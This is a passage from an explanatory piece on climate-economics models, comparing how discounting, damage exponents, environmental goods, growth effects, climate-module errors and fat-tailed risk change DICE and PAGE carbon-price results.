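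Discounting matters more for the carbon price than for the temperature. The other updates raised the 2020 price from $39 to $82 per ton of CO2 with Nordhaus's discounting kept, and adding the median ρ and η raised it to $208. Hänsel and colleagues concluded that discounting had the largest effect of any single update on both the temperature and the price, which is compatible with the other updates together having a larger effect on the temperature. The headline finding that the UN's targets are "optimal" in DICE does not depend entirely on the survey, since Nordhaus's own discounting leads to 2.0°C once the other updates are made.

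The result also depends on how one summarizes the economists' disagreement. The $208 price comes from running the model once with the median ρ and the median η, each taken separately. Hänsel and colleagues also ran the model for each of the 173 economists who had given both values, then took the median of the results at each date. That gave a 2020 price of $101 and warming of 1.8°C. Both methods are reasonable, but the first gives a carbon price about twice as high. Across the central 95% of economists, the price ranged from $17 to $520.

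### Agreement on the rate without agreement on the reasons

If the choice of ρ is ethical, economists have no special authority over it. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore sent the same questionnaire to 46 philosophers who had published on discounting (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, 2023). Of the 29 who replied, at most 15 gave any numbers and only 11 recommended a rate. Several philosophers were reluctant to reduce questions of justice to the parameters of a formula.

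Of the philosophers who did give a rate, all but one found 2% acceptable, and their average was 2.27%, the same as the economists'. With so few answers, Nesje and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. They did find that philosophers set ρ lower and gave more weight to ethics as opposed to market returns, an average of 78.5% compared with 61.5% among economists.

The philosophers' median values were 0.075% for ρ and 1.25 for η, compared with 0.5% and 1 for the economists. When Nesje and colleagues ran the updated DICE with each pair, they got carbon prices of $219 and $227 per ton of CO2 in 2020, and almost the same path of warming. The results are close because both pairs give a discount rate of about 2.1% under the Ramsey rule. At the economists' median growth forecast of 1.6%, the philosophers' rate is 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6%, and the economists' is 0.5% + 1 × 1.6%. The philosophers'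 lower ρ gives more weight to future people, while their higher η gives more weight to the poor. Because both groups expect future people to be richer, these differences almost exactly offset each other.

Expert opinion on r is therefore fairly concentrated, and closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%, but experts still disagree about the reasons for it. That disagreement would affect the result if growth stopped, contrary to the forecast. The philosophers' values would then make $100 of damage a century away worth $93 today, and the economists' would make it worth $61. One philosopher recommended two values of η, although the formula takes only one: 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, including climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. An η of 0 means that harm to future people is not discounted on the grounds that they are expected to be richer.

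## The Stern team's runs of PAGE

In 2007 Simon Dietz of the Stern team, Chris Hope, and Nicola Patmore of the UK environment department tested whether discounting alone explained the Review's high damage estimates. In *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change* they reran PAGE and argued that how a modeller treats risk and how far the model allows for very severe damage can matter just as much as discounting.

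The Stern team based each estimate on 1,000 random draws of PAGE's 31 uncertain inputs. They calculated discounted welfare along the path each draw produced, averaged the results, and converted the average into the Review's measure, a permanent cut in consumption. Averaging welfare instead of consumption gives bad outcomes extra weight, because losing a dollar reduces welfare more on paths where people are poorer.

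Before discounting, the mean loss is 2.6% of world output in 2100 and 11.3% in 2200. In 2200, 90% of the draws fall between 2.9% and 29.4%.

### Best guesses, averages and the damage exponent

With the Review's values, ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, the mean loss was 11.1% of consumption. Dietz, Hope and Patmore then changed either ρ or the treatment of risk:

| Run | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| The Review's values, full treatment of risk | 11.1% |
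| ρ raised to 1.5% | 3.3% |
| every uncertain input at its most likely value | 3.5% |
| every uncertain input at its mean | 8.0% |
| random draws, but welfare calculated from average consumption | 10.4% |

Raising ρ lowers the loss by 7.8 percentage points, and replacing the random draws with best guesses lowers it by 7.6. An economist who tried only the second change could have concluded that the Review's high damage estimate came from its treatment of risk.

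Aversion to risk explains little of the 7.6 points. Moving from the inputs' most likely values to their means adds 4.5 points, using the full spread of the inputs adds 2.4, and valuing each path separately adds only 0.7. The means are higher than the most likely values because several inputs have a long tail of bad values. PAGE draws the damage exponent γ from a range of 1 to 3, with a peak at 1.3 and a mean of about 1.8. When warming doubles from 2.5°C to 5°C, damage rises 2.5-fold at the peak value, 3.4-fold at the mean and eightfold at the top of the range.

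This also makes the comparison a weaker explanation of the gap with Nordhaus, because his best guesses were not PAGE's most likely values. DICE uses a γ of 2, which is above PAGE's mean, and Dietz, Hope and Patmore acknowledge that Nordhaus had already added catastrophe risk to DICE in 1999. The run with every input at its mean may therefore represent his approach better, and its result is only 3.1 points below that of the full treatment.

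The damage exponent, γ, had a larger effect. With ρ and η still at Stern's values, fixing γ at 1 gave a mean loss of 5.4%, fixing it at 2 gave 10.4%, and fixing it at 3 gave 33.3%. Moving from DICE's exponent of 2 to the top of PAGE's range, 3, more than triples the loss. But nobody had measured γ for severe warming. Dietz, Hope and Patmore describe it as "essentially assumed", since studies of actual impacts become very sparse beyond 4°C or 5°C. High values are also unlikely in PAGE, where only about 7% of draws from the distribution above have a γ over 2.5.

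### How closely PAGE resembles DICE

The PAGE results include the three pairs of ρ and η from Nordhaus's 2007 runs, so they allow a fairly direct test of his premise that the Review's model had the same analytical structure as DICE. The high-climate scenario in the last column adds natural feedbacks, such as methane released by thawing permafrost. These feedbacks raise mean warming from 3.9°C to 4.3°C in 2100 and from 7.4°C to 8.6°C in 2200.

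| Values of ρ and η | DICE carbon price, per ton of carbon | PAGE mean loss, baseline climate | PAGE mean loss, high climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's (1.5%, 2) | $35 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Stern's (0.1%, 1) | $360 | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| Stern's ρ, higher η (0.1%, 3) | $36 | 1.3% | 13.2% |

In the baseline climate, PAGE follows the same pattern as DICE, and Nordhaus's premise works well. Stern's values raise the result tenfold, and increasing η to 3 brings it almost all the way back down. Consumption grows by 1.3% a year in PAGE, so the Ramsey rule gives the first and third rows nearly equal discount rates, 4.1% and 4.0%.

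It fails in the high-climate scenario, where the same two rows give losses of 1.7% and 13.2%. A higher η discounts a richer future more heavily, but it also gives more weight to draws in which people end up poor. The standard DICE run follows a single path on which consumption keeps growing, so only the first effect appears. In PAGE, the second effect can outweigh the first if a few draws are bad enough. At η = 3 in the high-climate scenario, 95% of the draws give a loss below 5.3%, and the other 5% raise the mean to 13.2%.

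PAGE also uses growth as a fixed input, and the Stern team set saving at 20% of output. Changing ρ in PAGE therefore changes only the weight on each year's consumption, while in DICE it also changes investment, output and emissions. The jump in saving that Nordhaus found when he ran DICE with Stern's values cannot occur in PAGE.

PAGE's separate catastrophe term is a smaller difference than it sounds, because PAGE multiplies the chance of a large loss by the size of the loss, so no path contains a sudden collapse. Once warming passes a threshold, most likely 5°C, the chance rises by about 10 percentage points per degree. The loss is most likely 10% of GDP. At 7.4°C, the most likely values give 24% × 10%, or 2.4% of GDP. Dietz, Hope and Patmore call the equation "a genuine guesstimate". Moving the threshold from 8°C to 2°C raised the mean loss from 7.3% to 13.6%.

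### Changing ρ and γ together

The effects of ρ and γ depend on each other. A higher γ adds damage mainly after 2100, when warming is severe, and a higher ρ removes most of the weight from those years. The clearest example comes from runs with η = 3, an extreme setting that exposes the effect:

| Mean loss at η = 3 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| γ = 3 | 13.1% | 51.9% |

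Suppose one economist holds the values that produce the 0.4% loss and another holds those that produce the 51.9% loss, a difference of 51.5 points. If an analyst changes ρ first, the loss rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, so the analyst attributes 0.5 points to discounting and the other 51.0 to damage. If the analyst changes γ first, the loss rises to 13.1%, and the remaining 38.8 points are attributed to discounting. Discounting therefore explains either 1% or 75% of the disagreement, depending on which parameter the analyst changes first.

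Averaging the two orders avoids having to choose between them. This attributes (0.5 + 38.8) / 2 = 19.65 points to discounting and (51.0 + 12.7) / 2 = 31.85 to damage. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the gains from a joint project. It treats both inputs equally, but it doesn't show that neither change accounts for most of the gap by itself. Changing only ρ adds 0.5 points, changing only γ adds 12.7, and the other 38.3 appear only when both change.

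The choice of scale also matters. Lowering ρ multiplies the loss by about 2 when γ is 1 and by 4 when γ is 3, while raising γ multiplies it by at least 30 at either value of ρ. An analyst who compared these ratios would conclude that damage was the larger source of disagreement, whichever parameter they changed first.

The size of the 51.9% is unreliable. At those settings 95% of the draws imply losses below 13.8%, so a few draws determine the mean. Dietz, Hope and Patmore capped damage at 99% of output, and with η = 3 the worst losses weigh very heavily. In an invented one-period example, one draw in 1,000 loses 90% of consumption and the others lose nothing. At η = 3 this is as bad as a certain loss of 4.6%. If the bad draw loses 99% instead, the equivalent certain loss is 70% at η = 3 but only 0.5% at η = 1. A different set of 1,000 draws, or a different cap, could therefore change the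 result a great deal.

The order still matters at Stern's own η of 1. In the high-climate scenario, the four results are:

| Mean loss at η = 1 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely values for all inputs | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Full treatment of risk | 4.2% | 14.7% |

Here discounting accounts for 3.2 of the 13.3 points if it changes first and 10.5 if it changes last. Averaging over the two orders gives 6.85 points for discounting and 6.45 for the treatment of risk. These figures are better evidence than the dramatic case at η = 3 for the Stern team's claim that the two matter about equally, although they still take PAGE's most likely values as the alternative.

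### One-at-a-time and global sensitivity analysis

Economists in the dispute mostly tested sensitivity by changing one assumption, recording the result, and resetting it before changing the next. This method is easy to follow, but it leaves out cases where several inputs differ at once. Starting from the 0.4% loss in the first of the two tables above, changing ρ alone adds 0.5 points and changing γ alone adds 12.7. Adding both increases to the 0.4% predicts a loss of 13.6% when both inputs change, but PAGE gives 51.9%. Starting from the 51.9% loss, changing only ρ back removes 38.8 points and changing only γ back removes 51.0, which together exceed the entire loss.

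*What do I make of your Latinorum* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) borrows a comparison for changing a model's inputs one at a time. It is like testing a scaffold built from several ladders by shaking one ladder at a time, which is a poor test of whether the whole scaffold is safe. Changing one input at a time is still widespread. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) found that 42% of the highly cited papers it reviewed failed to explore the range of their inputs properly.

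Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times with random draws, and then works out how much of the variation in the results comes from each input. In the variance-based version, the share due to input X_i alone is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the model's result. The numerator comes from holding X_i at one value, averaging Y over all the other inputs, and measuring how much that average varies as X_i changes. If the shares of the single inputs add up to less than 1, the rest comes from interactions.

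The four results at η = 3 can serve as a small example if both values of each input are equally likely. The average loss is 6.75% when ρ is 1.5% and 26.4% when ρ is 0.1%. For γ, the two averages are 0.65% and 32.5%. The formula attributes 22% of the variance to ρ alone, 57% to γ alone and 21% to their interaction. These shares don't depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, but they do depend on the probabilities, and would be different if γ = 3 were much less likely than γ = 1.

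### Global sensitivity analysis of DICE

In the working paper *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012) applied global methods to the 2007 version of DICE. They began with eight inputs that Nordhaus had selected for his own uncertainty analysis and kept his probability distributions for them. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon in 2005 and about 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105.

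They also showed how unstable results can be when an analyst changes one input at a time. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increased emissions in 2105 by 445%, but raising it by six increased them by only 29%. The analyst's view of how much productivity growth matters would therefore depend on how far they raised it.

Next they varied all of DICE's inputs by up to 10% in either direction and ran the model 10,000 times. They ranked the inputs by how far the whole distribution of results shifts when one input is held fixed, rather than by variance. The most influential input for the social cost of carbon was capital's share in production, which had hardly figured in the public dispute. The damage exponent came second, climate sensitivity third, η fourth and ρ ninth. For the optimal carbon tax in 2015, the damage exponent came first, η fourth and ρ tenth. Nordhaus's eight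 inputs had included the coefficient that sets the level of damage but not the exponent.

ρ's rank depends on the range of values tested, as it does in Hope and Newbery's ranking of PAGE's inputs. A 10% range around 1.5% runs from 1.35% to 1.65%, and even the 20% range that Anderson and colleagues used as a check goes no lower than 1.2%, far above Stern's 0.1%. Using the same percentage range for every input also gives η a larger effect than ρ. With growth of 2% a year and η at 2, a 10% change in η moves the discount rate by 0.4 percentage points, while a 10% change in ρ moves it by 0.15.

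### Saltelli and d'Hombres's criticism

The Stern team released its first sensitivity analysis as a postscript almost immediately after the Review. A reviewer of Stern's later book *The Global Deal* recalled that this was "to no avail", since the criticism of his ρ continued. In *Sensitivity Analysis Didn't Help* (2010), Andrea Saltelli and Beatrice d'Hombres argued that the method was at fault. Both Stern and Nordhaus had relied on one-at-a-time tests, and according to Anderson and colleagues, the paper concluded that neither side's use of sensitivity analysis supported its conclusions.

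The criticism applies less to the PAGE runs of 2007. Each result is the average of 1,000 draws in which many other inputs vary together, and several sets of runs change η along with a second input. But Dietz, Hope and Patmore did not calculate how much of the total variation came from each input. They also report results for a damage exponent of γ = 3 with ρ = 1.5% only at η = 3, so a reader who accepts Stern's η but rejects his ρ cannot tell how much the exponent matters.

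A variance-based analysis would have needed a probability distribution for ρ, which raises the same problem as averaging discount rates when people disagree about values. An analyst could instead repeat the global analysis of the empirical inputs for each pair of ρ and η that somebody defends. Readers could then see whether the damage exponent matters more under Stern's ethics than under Nordhaus's.

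Global methods also cover only the uncertainties that somebody has put into the model. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues describe a Dutch calculation that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers later listed 35 assumptions behind it. The ones they considered most problematic were in figures the model took from epidemiology, outside its chain of calculation. The most influential assumptions had some of the weakest support. PAGE's damage exponent can be criticised on similar grounds.

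*When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the Review more broadly for calculating GDP losses 200 years ahead. Dietz, Hope and Patmore partly agree. They warn against taking such estimates literally but think the models are useful for rough magnitudes and for showing the effects of choosing a particular ρ or η. They also maintain that the Review's case for stabilizing greenhouse gases rested first on its separate evidence about particular impacts of climate change.

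## DICE runs that kept a high discount rate and still called for deep cuts

Nordhaus argued that the Stern Review's case for fast cuts would not hold at market-based discount rates. The PAGE runs cast doubt on that claim, but they came from Stern's side and used Stern's model. Between 2008 and 2014, three groups of researchers tested it more directly by keeping Nordhaus's discounting in DICE and changing other assumptions. Each group found assumptions under which the optimal cuts in DICE are much faster than those Nordhaus recommended.

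### Adding an environmental good

Standard DICE contains a single good. A dollar's worth of any product makes up for a dollar's worth of climate damage, whether the damage is to a harvest or a coral reef. In 2008 Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review*, divided consumption into two parts. Material consumption, C, grows with the economy. An environmental good, E, which stands for things like clean water and biodiversity, does not grow, and warming reduces it. Welfare then depends on a combination of the two:

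[(1 − b) × C^(1 − 1/σ) + b × E^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here b determines the environmental good's initial share of consumption, which Sterner and Persson set at 10%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people replace one good with the other. Sterner and Persson set σ at 0.5, so if the relative price of the environmental good rises by 1%, people buy only 0.5% less of it relative to other goods.

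When σ is this low, the environmental good becomes more valuable as other goods become plentiful. If C grows tenfold and E stays the same, the relative price of E rises a hundredfold, and its share of the value of all consumption rises from 10% to 53%. If warming then destroys a tenth of the environmental good, the loss is worth about 11% of material consumption, compared with about 1.1% at today's prices. Standard DICE would count it as 1.1% in both cases.

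| Run | CO2 in 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's ρ, one good | over 600 ppm | eventually over 3.5°C |
| Nordhaus's ρ, environmental good with σ = 0.5 | about 450 ppm | slightly over 2°C, then falling |
| Stern's ρ, one good | just under 450 ppm | about 2°C |

The environmental good therefore lowers CO2 in 2100 about as much as switching to Stern's ρ. Emissions fall more slowly at first than with Stern's ρ, but further later on, as the environmental good becomes more expensive. Sterner and Persson used a ρ that starts at 3% and declines slowly, as in older versions of DICE, so they discounted future welfare more heavily than Nordhaus did in his 2007 runs. They reported emissions and concentrations but no carbon prices.

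Sterner and Persson also doubled the damage at 2.5°C of warming from 1.05% to 2.10% of GDP, to include harm outside markets as the Stern Review had. The runs in the first two rows both include this doubling and differ only in whether the extra damage reduces ordinary consumption or the environmental good, so the fall from over 600 ppm to 450 is the effect of relative prices. They showed no run with the original damage, so the effect of the doubling alone is unknown.

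The result depends heavily on σ. With σ at 1, the environmental good keeps a constant share of the value of consumption, and emissions are close to those in the first row. Raising the good's initial share to 20%, with σ at 0.5, lowers CO2 in 2100 to 400 ppm. Sterner and Persson conceded that σ is hard to estimate for such a broad category, but they argued for a low value because the goods that are hardest to replace take up a growing share of total spending as they become scarce. Losing 1% of the world's food, for example, would be a small cost, but losing half of it would cost far more than fifty times as much, because people would pay almost anything for the rest. This is a good reason to expect a low σ for some goods, but it does not establish 0.5 for all of them together.

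### Multiplying output or subtracting from welfare

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, explained why a change of this kind has such a large effect. He compared two ways of including damage in welfare. With η at 2, and leaving out constants, they are

- multiplicative: U = −(1/C) × (1 + θT²)
- additive: U = −(1/C) − θT²

where T is warming and θ sets the size of the damage. At today's level of consumption, with C set to 1, the two are identical.

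DICE uses the multiplicative form, in which a given amount of warming reduces consumption by the same percentage however rich people are. With η at 2, losing 5% of consumption reduces the welfare of someone twenty times richer by only a twentieth as much. In the additive form, the same warming causes the same loss of welfare at any income. Weitzman did not say which form was right, but he thought the multiplicative form appropriate if warming mainly makes food more expensive and increases the use of air conditioning. He thought the additive form appropriate if warming mainly harms things that money cannot easily replace, such as health and biodiversity.

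In his example, consumption grows by 2% a year, ρ is zero, and 2°C of warming would cost 2% of consumption at today's incomes. To prevent 4°C of warming 150 years from now, people today would give up 0.4% of their consumption under the multiplicative form and 7.5% under the additive form. The second figure is almost twenty times the first because consumption grows twentyfold over 150 years. If ρ is 1.5% instead, the two figures fall to about 0.04% and 0.85%. In this example, switching to the additive form therefore multiplies the figure by about twice as much as lowering ρ from Nordhaus's value to zero.

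The multiplicative form discounts future warming at ρ + g when η is 2, and the additive form discounts it at ρ alone. Weitzman showed that Sterner and Persson's welfare function is the same as the additive form when σ is 0.5 and η is 2, the values he took them to use. With those values, the price of the environmental good rises at g/σ, or 2g, which cancels the ηg term in the Ramsey rule.

Stern's η of 1 has a similar effect even in the multiplicative form. As in Nordhaus's wrinkle example, growth cancels out, and a given amount of warming reduces welfare by the same amount at any income. So two economists could give future warming much the same weight for unrelated reasons, one because of a view about inequality between generations and the other because of a view about whether wealth can replace nature.

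### Climate sensitivity and the damage exponent together

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, varied two DICE parameters, climate sensitivity (3°C by default) and the damage exponent γ (2 by default), and left the discounting unchanged. They also removed a ceiling on temperature and a floor under the capital stock, limits that would have prevented the worst outcomes.

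Instead of carbon prices, they reported how long the optimal policy takes to eliminate emissions:

| | Climate sensitivity 3°C | Climate sensitivity 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 200 years | more than 100 years |
| γ = 4 or 5 | 100 years or less | 30 years or less |

Ackerman and colleagues put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 10°C at about 1%. They concluded that DICE forecasts disaster only when both climate sensitivity and the damage exponent, γ, are raised. This is true of consumption without climate policy. With γ at 2 or 3, consumption per person never falls below its starting level, even with a climate sensitivity of 10°C. The conclusion fits the policy results less well, because raising γ alone cuts the time to zero emissions by at least half.

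A higher γ increases the damage from moderate warming as well as severe warming, because Ackerman and colleagues kept the damage at 1°C fixed. In their formula, 2.5°C of warming reduces output by 1.7% when γ is 2 and by 10% when γ is 4. An economist who trusts the existing studies of damage at 2.5°C could therefore reject the higher exponent and still believe that damage rises steeply beyond that point.

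Ackerman and colleagues drew both numbers at random, up to 500,000 times. Emissions took an average of 180 years to reach zero, hardly less than the standard 200, because most draws had moderate values. The researchers put little weight on that average, since they considered their own probability distribution for γ "arbitrary" and "fact-free". Each run also assumes that governments learn the true values before choosing a policy, so the average doesn't show what governments should do while they are still uncertain.

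### Damage to growth

In standard DICE, climate damage reduces output in the year it occurs, and technology improves on a preset path regardless of warming. In *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk* (2014; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2015), Dietz and Stern also let warming harm the sources of growth. They used the 2010 version of DICE and kept its ρ of 1.5% and η of 1.5.

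They tried two versions of this change. Both started with the same total damage at each temperature as in DICE and moved part of it from output to capital or productivity. In the first version, that part destroys capital, and the economy also loses knowledge because firms learn by investing. In the second, it reduces productivity, which recovers slowly.

Dietz and Stern then made damages rise more steeply with warming. In standard DICE, 4°C of warming costs 4% of output. They tried a function, proposed by Weitzman, in which half of output is lost at 6°C, and a harsher one in which half is lost at 4°C. Finally, they replaced the single value for climate sensitivity with a probability distribution that has a long tail of high values. Prices are in 2005 dollars.

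| Version of DICE | Emissions cut in 2015 | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | $44 |
| Damage to capital | 21% | $76 |
| Damage to productivity | 27% | $118 |
| Damage to productivity, half of output lost at 6°C | 29% | $133 |
| Damage to productivity, half of output lost at 4°C | 40% | $233 |
| As above, with uncertain climate sensitivity | 48% | $329 |

Carbon prices range from about $12 to about $90 per ton of CO2. All the changes together raise the price more than sevenfold, compared with the tenfold increase Nordhaus got by switching to Stern's discounting. They also cut emissions to almost zero by 2045, while standard DICE cuts them by only 45% by 2105.

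Damage to productivity alone raises the price by a factor of 2.7. Dietz and Stern did not report results for steeper damage or uncertain climate sensitivity in the standard growth model, so neither change alone has a comparable figure. Their other results show that the effect of uncertainty depends on the damage function. In the productivity version, making climate sensitivity uncertain lowers the price from $118 to $110 when damage follows DICE's gentle curve, because more than half of the distribution lies below 3°C. When half of output is lost at 4°C, the same change raises the price from $233 to $329, because the few very hot outcomes do much more harm.

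Although Dietz and Stern kept ρ and η high, the consumption discount rate r can still fall, because it depends on growth. In standard DICE without emission cuts, consumption per person grows more than fifteenfold in two centuries, or about 1.4% a year, and the Ramsey rule gives an average r of about 3.5%. If half of output is lost at 4°C, consumption ends around or below today's level. Growth then averages zero or less, and r averages 1.5% or less, about the same as Stern's 1.4%. Emission cuts restore much of the growth, so r is higher on the optimal path. Even so, severe damage raises the carbon price partly by lowering the discount rate, which makes it hard to separate the effects of damage and discounting.

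The assumption that 4°C of warming would cut output by half is a judgement. Dietz and Stern pointed out that temperatures have probably not stayed that high for at least ten million years, and argued that a 50% loss may be no less plausible than a 4% loss. They also warned that DICE leaves out the cost of changing the economy quickly, so the largest early cuts might not be feasible.

### Errors in the climate equations

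Neither side in the original dispute had questioned how quickly temperatures rise in the models after emissions increase, but later work found errors there too.

In *On the physics of three integrated assessment models*, Calel and Stainforth (2017) compared DICE, PAGE and FUND, an IAM developed by the economist Richard Tol. They gave all three the same path of radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, but the projected temperatures still differed by up to 0.39°C in 2100 and 1.61°C in 2300. Most of the difference came from the values of physical parameters, and the rest came from structure, since DICE lets heat pass into the deep ocean and the other two do not. They also found that the 2013 revision of DICE had cut the deep ocean's capacity to absorb heat by 70%, and could find no physical explanation for the change.

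The economic importance of these differences depends on the disputed discount rate and damage function. Calel and Stainforth compared the damage implied by the highest and lowest temperature forecasts in the scenario with the highest emissions. With a discount rate of 5% and Nordhaus's damage function, the gap is $6 trillion in present value, or 0.2% of future output. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raises the gap to 6.6% of future output, and also switching to Weitzman's steeper damage function raises it to 29%. They accepted that discounting and damage may matter more than the physics, but thought the physical disagreements might be easier to resolve.

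In *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (2020), Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues tested DICE, PAGE and FUND against 256 combinations of climate science models. They simulated adding 100 billion tons of carbon to the air at once and measured how long the resulting warming took to peak. It took about 10 years in the climate science models, but 55 in the 2013 version of DICE, 68 in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in the 2016 version of DICE.

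A delay like this makes damage arrive later, so discounting reduces its present value more. Dietz and colleagues attached climate modules with different delays but similar long-run warming to DICE's economy. The optimal carbon price in 2020 was $27 per ton of CO2 with a delay of about 10 years and $18 with a delay of 112 years. Switching the government to Stern's ρ and η, while households kept the standard values, raised the price by 50% with the shorter delay and 68% with the longer one. Some of the discount rate's apparent importance therefore came from a mistake about physics, and replacing DICE's climate module could reduce that importance without any change of view about ethics or markets.

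The 2016 version of DICE produced a carbon price of $37, which was higher than the $30 Dietz and colleagues found using the climate module that best matched current science. The 2016 version warms too slowly at first but too much in the long run, and the second error raises the price by more than the first lowers it. A model's carbon price can therefore look reasonable even when its climate equations are badly wrong. The same errors made the 2°C target look much more expensive than it was. Meeting it at least cost required a 2020 carbon price of $143 in the 2016 version and $48 with the better module.

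### The evidence behind the damage function

The tests with steeper damage are only as persuasive as the case for abandoning Nordhaus's damage function. In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) argued that economists should reject such estimates altogether. They contrasted Nordhaus's 2018 figures, a loss of 2.1% of world income at 3°C of warming and 7.9% at 6°C, with forecasts from natural scientists. One forecast is that 5.5°C of warming would give New York 55 days a year when heat and humidity could kill a healthy person.

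Keen and colleagues also criticized how economists had produced the numbers. In 1991 Nordhaus estimated that the damage he could quantify at 3°C of warming came to only about 0.25% of US national income. He raised this to about 1% to cover what he had left out, called the adjustment "purely ad hoc", and gave a "hunch" that the total would not exceed 2%. Keen and colleagues objected that economists had treated indoor industries as if climate change could not affect them. A factory sheltered from the weather can still depend on farms, ports and workers exposed to it.

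Their most specific charge is that Nordhaus misread a 2008 survey of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. He had cited the survey, led by Timothy Lenton, one of the critics, as consistent with a smooth damage function. He took it to show that no critical tipping point has a time horizon under 300 years until warming reaches at least 3°C. But Lenton's team had warned that the Greenland ice sheet could pass its threshold at 1°C to 2°C, possibly this century. The 300 years was how long the ice would then take to melt.

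Lenton is right about what the survey found, but Nordhaus's point is partly valid in a model that discounts heavily. If the ice takes centuries to melt, much of the damage comes late, and market discounting gives it little weight today. Nordhaus also included catastrophe in his damage estimates. He estimated that a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation could cost 25% to 30% of world GDP, and this risk made up about half of his total damage at 3°C. The total remained small because he put the chance of a collapse at only 0.6% at that temperature, a probability critics can reasonably dispute.

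The best defence of the standard function is that it summarizes studies of crops, energy use and other sectors, mostly for warming of 2.5°C to 3°C. It has no comparable support at 5°C. According to Dietz and Stern, Nordhaus himself described such functions as placeholders that needed further research. The critics' evidence is a strong reason not to rely on a quadratic curve for severe warming, but it does not show that half of output would be lost at 4°C or 6°C, since nobody has measured that. Keen and colleagues claimed that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damage. Ackerman and colleagues had already produced a collapse in consumption with DICE, though only after removing the limits on temperature and capital.

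Anyone who doubted DICE's damage exponent could change its value in the published code and rerun the model. Users could not do the same with the elasticity of substitution, σ, because DICE had only one good. Nordhaus had in effect assumed that money could replace any environmental loss. Sterner and Persson had to add a second good and write a new welfare function before economists could ask whether σ was closer to 0.5 or to 1.

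## Weitzman's and Pindyck's objections to the models

Most of the economists discussed so far changed an input or equation in DICE or PAGE and reran the model. Martin Weitzman of Harvard and Robert Pindyck of MIT doubted that either model could settle the question. Weitzman argued that the case for cutting emissions depends mainly on rare disasters, which the models barely represent. Pindyck argued that economists know too little about the models' main equations for the results to mean much.

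### Catastrophe insurance

In his 2007 review of the Stern Review, Weitzman accepted the critics' explanation of its numbers. He reduced the dispute to whether the world should give up 1% of its output now to avoid losing 5% a century later. The benefit per dollar spent is

5 × e^(100(g − r))

Each dollar spent buys about $4.50 of benefits with Stern's growth rate of 1.3% and discount rate of 1.4%, but only about 9 cents with a growth rate of 2% and the critics' discount rate of 6%.

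Weitzman still thought the Review might be right for another reason. Scientists' estimates at the time implied roughly a 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century. People can offset mild warming with air conditioners and sea walls, but Weitzman could not think of an investment that would make up for mass extinctions. He therefore saw emission cuts largely as insurance against extreme warming.

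Weitzman suspected that fear of catastrophe also lay behind the Review's urgency. He suggested that because PAGE could not properly represent that fear, Stern's team had expressed it through very low values of ρ and η. He wrote that "the hidden core meaning of Stern vs. Critics may be about tails vs. middle", where the tails are the rare extremes of a probability distribution. Weitzman was guessing about motives, and Stern had given ethical reasons for his ρ. If he was right, though, Nordhaus's runs showed which parameter values produced the high carbon price but not why Stern's team wanted fast cuts.

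Weitzman did not endorse those cuts himself. He recommended increasing emission cuts gradually and researching both early warning signs and emergency measures, such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments could reconsider in ten or twenty years. By 2010 he had less faith in waiting, because a warning might come too late to help. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010) cites a study implying that if CO2 peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 a century later.

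### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) formalized the insurance argument as the dismal theorem. If the probability of ever larger losses falls more slowly than the resulting loss of welfare grows, the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose a disaster reduces consumption to e^(−x) of its normal level, so that a higher x means a worse disaster. When η is above 1, the loss of utility grows roughly like e^((η−1)x). To find the expected loss, we multiply it by the probability density f(x) and add up the results for every x:

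expected loss ≈ sum over all x of f(x) × e^((η−1)x)

If f is a normal distribution, it eventually falls much faster than the exponential grows, so the sum is finite. If f falls only like a power of x, such as 1/x², the exponential eventually grows faster than f falls, so the sum is infinite. Economists call the normal distribution thin-tailed and the power-law distribution fat-tailed.

The invented example below uses η = 2 and sets normal consumption at 1, which makes utility −1/c.

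| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Probability, thin tail | Probability × loss | Probability, fat tail | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 400 | 0.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 900 | 1.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1 in 10^16 | almost 0 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.2 |

The expected loss settles at 0.10 with the thin tail. With the fat tail, each row adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit, even though the disasters have a combined probability of only 1.6%.

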